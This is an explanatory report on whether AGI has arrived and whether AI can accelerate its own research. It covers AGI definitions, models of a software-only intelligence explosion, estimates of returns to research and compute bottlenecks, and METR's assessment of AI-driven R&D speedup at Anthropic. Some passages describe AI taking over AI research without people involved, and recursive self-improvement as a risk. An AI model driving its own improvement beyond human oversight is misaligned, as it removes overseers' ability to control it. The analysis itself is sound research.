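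OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI with professionals on realistic work, but the company published no GDPval result for Astra, the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026. OpenAI's president therefore called the model AGI without the evidence most relevant to the company's own definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a much cruder standard, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent.

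The forecasting site Metaculus needs questions that somebody can eventually settle, so it lists specific tests in advance. It has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. Both require a single system to pass every test:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
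| Language and knowledge | Score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Average 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SATs in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car with a robot |

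Nothing in the weak column looks too difficult for the best models of late 2026. They could still fail the limit on SATs in the training data, because a model trained on much of the public internet will have seen far more than ten. Meeting the stronger criteria depends mostly on assembling the model car. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, and fitting small car parts together is probably harder. A system could therefore prove theorems that no mathematician can and still not meet Metaculus's criteria for general AI.

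The requirement for a single system also matters because, as the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems don't make any one of them general. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it.

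### The argument that it is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks general AI arrived years ago. He told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a system's generality is separate from its level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI was already here because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

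One objection is that these models learned only one task, predicting text. Agüera y Arcas answers that this task is special, because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics. He thinks language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models.

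This is a good argument about breadth. Goertzel also calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But if the first language models were AGI, then AGI arrived without speeding up AI research or changing the economy much. To predict when those effects will occur, forecasters need a more demanding definition.

Brockman sets a higher standard. He emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. A system that can operate any ordinary software can at least attempt most office work, which the models of 2023 could not, but it may not outperform the people who do that work.

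### The argument that it is not

The critics mostly accept that Astra is impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote that it was by several accounts a genuine advance. He was particularly pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, which he had long argued AI would need. But he doesn't know how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to perform best where a computer can check the answer, and to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks as a test, and would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

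Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, since even the best models don't reliably answer all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. By itself this is a weak objection, because people fall for simple optical illusions and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Such failures matter more if they make a system too unreliable to work unsupervised.

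Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much models need to read. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. That is a reasonable ambition, but people don't meet this standard either. Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results in mathematics, unless he means a kind of creativity that proving new theorems doesn't require.

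The lack of long-term memory is a more serious problem. A new employee is usually far more useful after six months than on the first day, because they have learned how the organization works and which mistakes to avoid. A model that can't store what it learns has to rely on notes and relearn much of the job each time. It might do nearly every task better than the employee on the first day but still be the worse choice over a year.

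Johnson doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI either, but mainly because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Sam Altman has gone further and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### How the definition moves the date

The overall score from Hendrycks and colleagues rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, it would reach 90% in spring 2028 and 100% in early 2029. But the score for long-term storage did not rise at all. If it stays at zero, the overall score could still reach 90% in 2028 but would never reach 100%, so a forecast of when general AI will arrive depends on which threshold the forecaster uses.

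Economic definitions show the same effect. In Davidson's 2023 model, about three years separate AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. Two people who accepted the whole model could still give dates years apart if one of them called a system general at the halfway point.

Different definitions may also explain part of the gap between Patel's and Erdil's forecasts. Patel's date of 2030 is for AI that equals the best experts in every field, while Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation. If full automation includes plumbing and nursing, Erdil could accept a much earlier date for Patel's milestone, though he also doubts that a software-only explosion is coming soon.

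Mowshowitz avoids some of this confusion by asking "time until what?" He distinguishes between when a capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when AI has taken over AI research and people are no longer involved. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which can do all of AI research and development without human help. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. For example, an AI might be able to design its successor even if it couldn't assemble a model car and forgot every conversation.

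## Whether AI research can accelerate itself without more chips

An AI that could do all of AI research might not set off a software-only explosion, in which progress accelerates without more chips. Its discoveries would produce a better AI researcher, but the next discoveries would be harder to make, and the company would have no extra chips to test them on. Progress would speed up if the gains in research ability outweighed these obstacles, and die away if they didn't.

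### One exponent sets the shape of growth

Let A stand for an AI system's capability. Modellers commonly assume that

rate of change of A = k × A^p,

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of change. The next doubling is also twice as large a step, so it takes exactly as long as the last one. For other values of p, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

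Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| p | First four doublings, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | A becomes infinite after about 15 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | A becomes infinite after about 41 months |

At p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take 41 months in total. At p = 1.1 the total time is also finite, but for the first few years measurements of A would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential.

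Ord derives p from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, known as the semi-endogenous growth model. In this model technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

- **A** is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing.
- **L** is the number of researchers, and **δ** is how productive each one is.
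- **λ** allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If it is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because they get in each other's way and make the same discoveries.
- **β** allows for ideas getting harder to find and is greater than zero. If it is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth.

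With a fixed number of human researchers the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. AI researchers change this because more efficient software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. If C is the computing power set aside for them, then L = C × A, and substituting this into the model gives

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

So p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ > β. Growth will accelerate even as ideas get steadily harder to find, provided that the growing AI workforce more than compensates.

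Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making themselves smarter. But the model is generous in assuming that AI does all of the research and in leaving out any chips for experiments.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent, called p here. In most of the papers that estimate r from data, it is the return to research, λ/β, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but they differ elsewhere. The return to research determines whether growth accelerates, but doesn't by itself determine how fast. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the return is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the return is still 2, but p is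 1.25, and the series of doublings that began with a 12-month doubling takes 75 months to finish instead of 41. From here on, r means the return to research.

### Each round of improvement takes time

The equations above treat progress as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI a better researcher. In practice, somebody has to build the discovery into a new system and start using it. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months to have an effect and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades.

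If each loop takes at least a fixed minimum time, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date, however large the gains. With p = 2, for example, A reaches infinity on a particular date in the continuous equation, but if each loop takes a fixed time, A grows doubly exponentially and remains finite.

Ord proves that infinite growth before a fixed date requires two things. The generation times must shrink quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those loops must add up to infinity. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if the gains are astronomical. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is about a century, and A reaches infinity by then even if the nth loop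 adds only 1/n to it.

The earlier example with p = 1.5 changes a great deal if each doubling is one loop and no loop can take less than three months:

| Growth in A | Months without a minimum | Months with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 34 | 34 |
| About 1,000-fold | 40 | 49 |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 41 | 79 |
| Infinite | 41 | never |

The minimum has no effect on the first five doublings. After that, A's growth rate stops rising and stays at 16-fold per year, which is still far faster than anything in the history of AI.

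*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that training runs can take three months or longer, which makes three months a realistic minimum for some loops of AI improving AI. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A company could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level sooner. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

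Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases, starting with the steady exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth could settle into a new, much steeper exponential. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might set this ceiling, which could be well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

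This seems a better picture of an explosion than a curve rising to infinity, and it changes which measurements matter most. Growth accelerates only while the loops keep getting shorter, so the height of the new exponential depends on how short they can get as well as on r. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

He also warns that some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work METR tests, but it might still learn new things more slowly than a person.

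### Estimates of the return to research

When software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency is easier to measure. For example, the computing needed to train a language model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Effort combines people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, and outsiders don't know how much companies spend on each.

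Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research labour have both tripled each year, which puts r at 1, the borderline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses central figures equivalent to efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and research labour 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 1.1. But its estimates range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold for efficiency and from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold for labour, so r could be as low as about 0.4 or as high as about 3.2.

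Other researchers are more confident that r is above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from the empirical evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

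Full automation would also greatly increase the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the company employs thousands of people. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, research would go about 32 times as fast, ignoring any feedback and the need for experiments.

These estimates of r all come from a period when companies were adding chips as well as people, so some of the progress may have depended on the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some methods help only in ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose those gains. With efficiency growing 1.5-fold and effort still tripling, r would be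 only 0.37.

The value of r may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of the training process and then can improve it no further. By the same weak-link argument, total efficiency can at most double if AI can improve only the steps that make up half the cost of training. Low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can likewise at most double in speed. A few months of acceleration could therefore come from such a spurt.

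If ideas are getting harder to find, that is some evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't rule one out. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarizes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Jones's model, this implies that β is above zero, but not that it is above λ.

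The central estimates range from 1 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty around them, so they suggest acceleration but can't establish it. A small error could put an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for acceleration. Ord adds that even a precise measurement would apply only to the range of capabilities it covered, and growth could change later.

### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If an AI workforce grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The extra researchers could make up for some of this by choosing experiments more carefully. How much they could make up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and computing power.

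If σ is above 1, research labour can replace experiments almost without limit, and whether growth explodes depends on the earlier condition on λ and β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits what extra labour can achieve. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI's help.

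Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests one can stand in for the other. The simplest version of their calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

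They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. When they counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

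So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments close to full size. The data are also poor, with just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the salary figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The figures for research computing are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio matters little if it stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did. A constant ratio also implies that the number of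 full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and the second calculation is about that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result "could be badly wrong".

Better experimental technique might loosen the limit set by compute. If researchers can learn from a model a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute they would otherwise use for one. A fixed advantage doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, because compute still limits the number of experiments. To change them, the advantage would have to keep growing, with AI learning to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small tests may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales.

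A limit on research effort can still leave room for a large speedup. Suppose that experiments account for half of all research costs. Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links in the economy applies here too, and it gives the most that unlimited free labour could add:

| σ between labour and computing | Maximum increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.61 | 3 times |
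| 0.83 | 30 times |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 0.61 as its central value and 0 to 0.83 as the plausible range. Its central case is close to one Davidson still considers plausible, in which progress is capped at several times today's pace. He thinks METR's findings at Anthropic count against the extreme case, in which extra labour is useless without extra chips, because progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. But the speedup was only about twofold, so it can't show whether there is a higher cap.

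### Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues against an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he says that better data could prove him wrong.

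His article links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who reach a milder conclusion. They multiply the strengths of three links:

loop strength = r × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability gained per unit of software efficiency).

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, on which a one-point gain takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. It puts r at 1, which means research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep up the pace. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the feedback loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

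That is a shortfall of less than a factor of two, compared with Naam's five to ten. Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way of estimating the middle link, which gives a much lower figure. One extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying that gain by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the increase in research effort, because a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its contribution. If the share is 10%, an extra point raises research effort by only 1.5–3%, which is five to ten times too little, the same range as Naam's.

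Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and it is changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth like that can't continue for long, but it means an estimate of the loop's strength can go out of date within months.

As AI does more of the research, the middle link gets stronger. In the limiting case where all research spending goes on running AI researchers, each point is worth the full 15–30%, enough to reach the threshold or to double it. If experiments take half of the money, each point is worth only about 8–15%, which puts the loop at the threshold or below it. **So even a loop that is several times too weak today could become strong enough after full automation, and the need for chips to run experiments could decide whether it does.**

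The threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving, which is part of r. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. Keeping their other assumptions the same, these give quite different requirements:

| Yearly improvement in software | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

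With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But the 9% comes from people's own reports of how much AI helps them, and effort may have grown faster than threefold, so this isn't a good reason to believe that an explosion has begun. The published inputs are too uncertain to show either that the loop is five times too weak or that it is strong enough.

Naam's other arguments, as Smith summarizes them, are that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later considerably weakened that last point, although the assessment covers only one company.

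Davidson reasons that if progress has sped up while hiring and computing for experiments have not, at least one link in the loop must be stronger than people thought. He now considers the link from better AI to more research labour much stronger than he used to, and has raised his estimate of the other two links only a little. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

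Cunningham and Whitfill said much the same in a July 2026 note for METR. They called their calibration very loose and said the most uncertain link was the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress. They listed several ways an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data and chips, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

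Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI does help to improve AI, but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. He expected at least a year of rapid progress, partly because coding assistants were making hard engineering problems manageable.

A feedback loop that never becomes self-sustaining could still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. Progress would not explode in the mathematical sense, but each year would bring as much of it as a decade did before.

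## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research, and there is now some direct evidence that this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI. But AI systems still often fail when they do research without human help.

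### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, with combined hours equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The staff didn't try the unreleased models themselves, so they relied on Anthropic's scores for those.

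Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. They compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
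| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

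METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 understates Anthropic's acceleration.

Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement of about 2, which also draws on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

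There is some sign that the unpublished evidence supports the same conclusion. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled its research speed. An unpublished version gave a central estimate only slightly under 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. These figures all come from Anthropic's data, so they can't rule out a mistake in the data, but they make it less likely that METR misread it.

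The cause is less certain than the speedup. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have sped it up by a factor of roughly 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors besides AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

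*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that METR found no compute or data bottleneck holding Anthropic back. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

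The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

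### Other explanations for the faster pace

One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a technique that had already sped up OpenAI's progress. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) teaches these models to work through a problem before answering. Few people credited OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because coding agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores show a similar change in late 2025. If the same technique doubled each company's rate of improvement once, AI assistance need not have caused either speedup.

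This is a serious objection, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. If METR is right that AI has since become the main cause, the objection explains less of the current pace, but METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted.

One unusually large model may also be distorting the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have used more compute than the earlier trend would predict. If so, the jump in scores could be temporary. The scores of released models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace.

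Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make that reading harder to defend, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. But dprkay (2026) replotted METR's points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If this is right, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's headline figure.

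### From twice the progress to ten times the uplift

If AI doubles a company's rate of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary uplift at about 10. She works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

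1. Progress in effective compute comes from training compute and from better software. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so software has to supply all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the progress, software progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
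2. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, doubling research effort takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra raises her range of 4 to 9 to "maybe" 10.

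An uplift of 10 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table below repeats the first two steps for several values within METR's range, assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress. The last three columns show the uplift required if labour has two thirds, half or one third of the weight in research and compute has the rest.

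| Overall speedup from AI | Speedup in software progress | Labour ⅔ | Labour ½ | Labour ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

If the right figure for overall progress is 1.4, an uplift of about 3 would be enough. An error of 0.6 in the first column therefore changes the required uplift almost threefold.

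The second step also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity were 0.61, even unlimited labour would raise research effort only about threefold, and a 2.5-fold increase would require an uplift of about 30. Hardly anyone thinks AI already helps that much. So either experiments limit research less than an elasticity of 0.61 implies, or AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes.

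A third possible explanation is that AI research has become easier. Davidson points out that some recent progress came about this way, for instance through the gains from reinforcement learning. If each unit of effort now produces more progress, researchers need less uplift to reach the same speed. This conflicts with Cotra's third step, in which each unit of effort produces less.

### How far to trust reports of uplift

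Cotra finds it striking that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

People are often bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken about 20% longer with it. METR had randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so it could compare their times with and without it.

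That trial used much older models, so it can't show whether AI slows anyone down today. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call its data unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these were probably people whom it helped a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It also could not measure time properly for people who ran several AI agents at once, because it is unclear what counts as an hour of work when agents do much of it.

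METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) compares people using two different AI models, so that no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

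This is the uplift from switching models, so the uplift over using no AI could be considerably larger. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed at this task, for example, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. But the study was a pilot with one task, which was to improve a single number, and making code run faster is close to the best case for AI. On a similar test at Anthropic, the speedup that models achieved by themselves rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that the company's figures are unaudited.

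Some of the disagreement about uplift comes from how the question is worded. Someone who makes twelve charts in an hour, when each used to take an hour, is twelve times as fast at making charts. But if only two of those charts were worth an hour's work, the real gain could be much closer to twofold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore asks whether a company would be equally happy with its AI or with staff who did everything four times as fast without it. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in the spring, the author thought an uplift that large was very unlikely in this sense.

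Surveys at AI companies also have more ordinary faults. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which made AI look less useful, so errors in company surveys do not always exaggerate AI's usefulness.

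Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. For a rough estimate of that gain, suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, coding and other work matter equally, and AI helps only with coding. By the same square-root rule as in Cotra's second step, eight times the code would make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

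If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the gain falls to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code also has little value, the gain falls further, to about 1.5. Any help from AI with reading, planning or analysing results would raise these figures.

Even the 2.8 implies an overall speedup of only about 1.3 by Cotra's first two steps. This doesn't contradict METR, because the models improved between spring and October. Uplift could have reached 10 by October, but only if it more than tripled in about five months or AI was already helping a great deal with work other than coding. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak support for both, since Cotra's number comes from a chain of uncertain assumptions and the staff's comes from emoji votes.

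### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published evidence of a different kind of acceleration, in how well its models predict text after pretraining. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss, a measure of this, for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who accepts that the release gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent.

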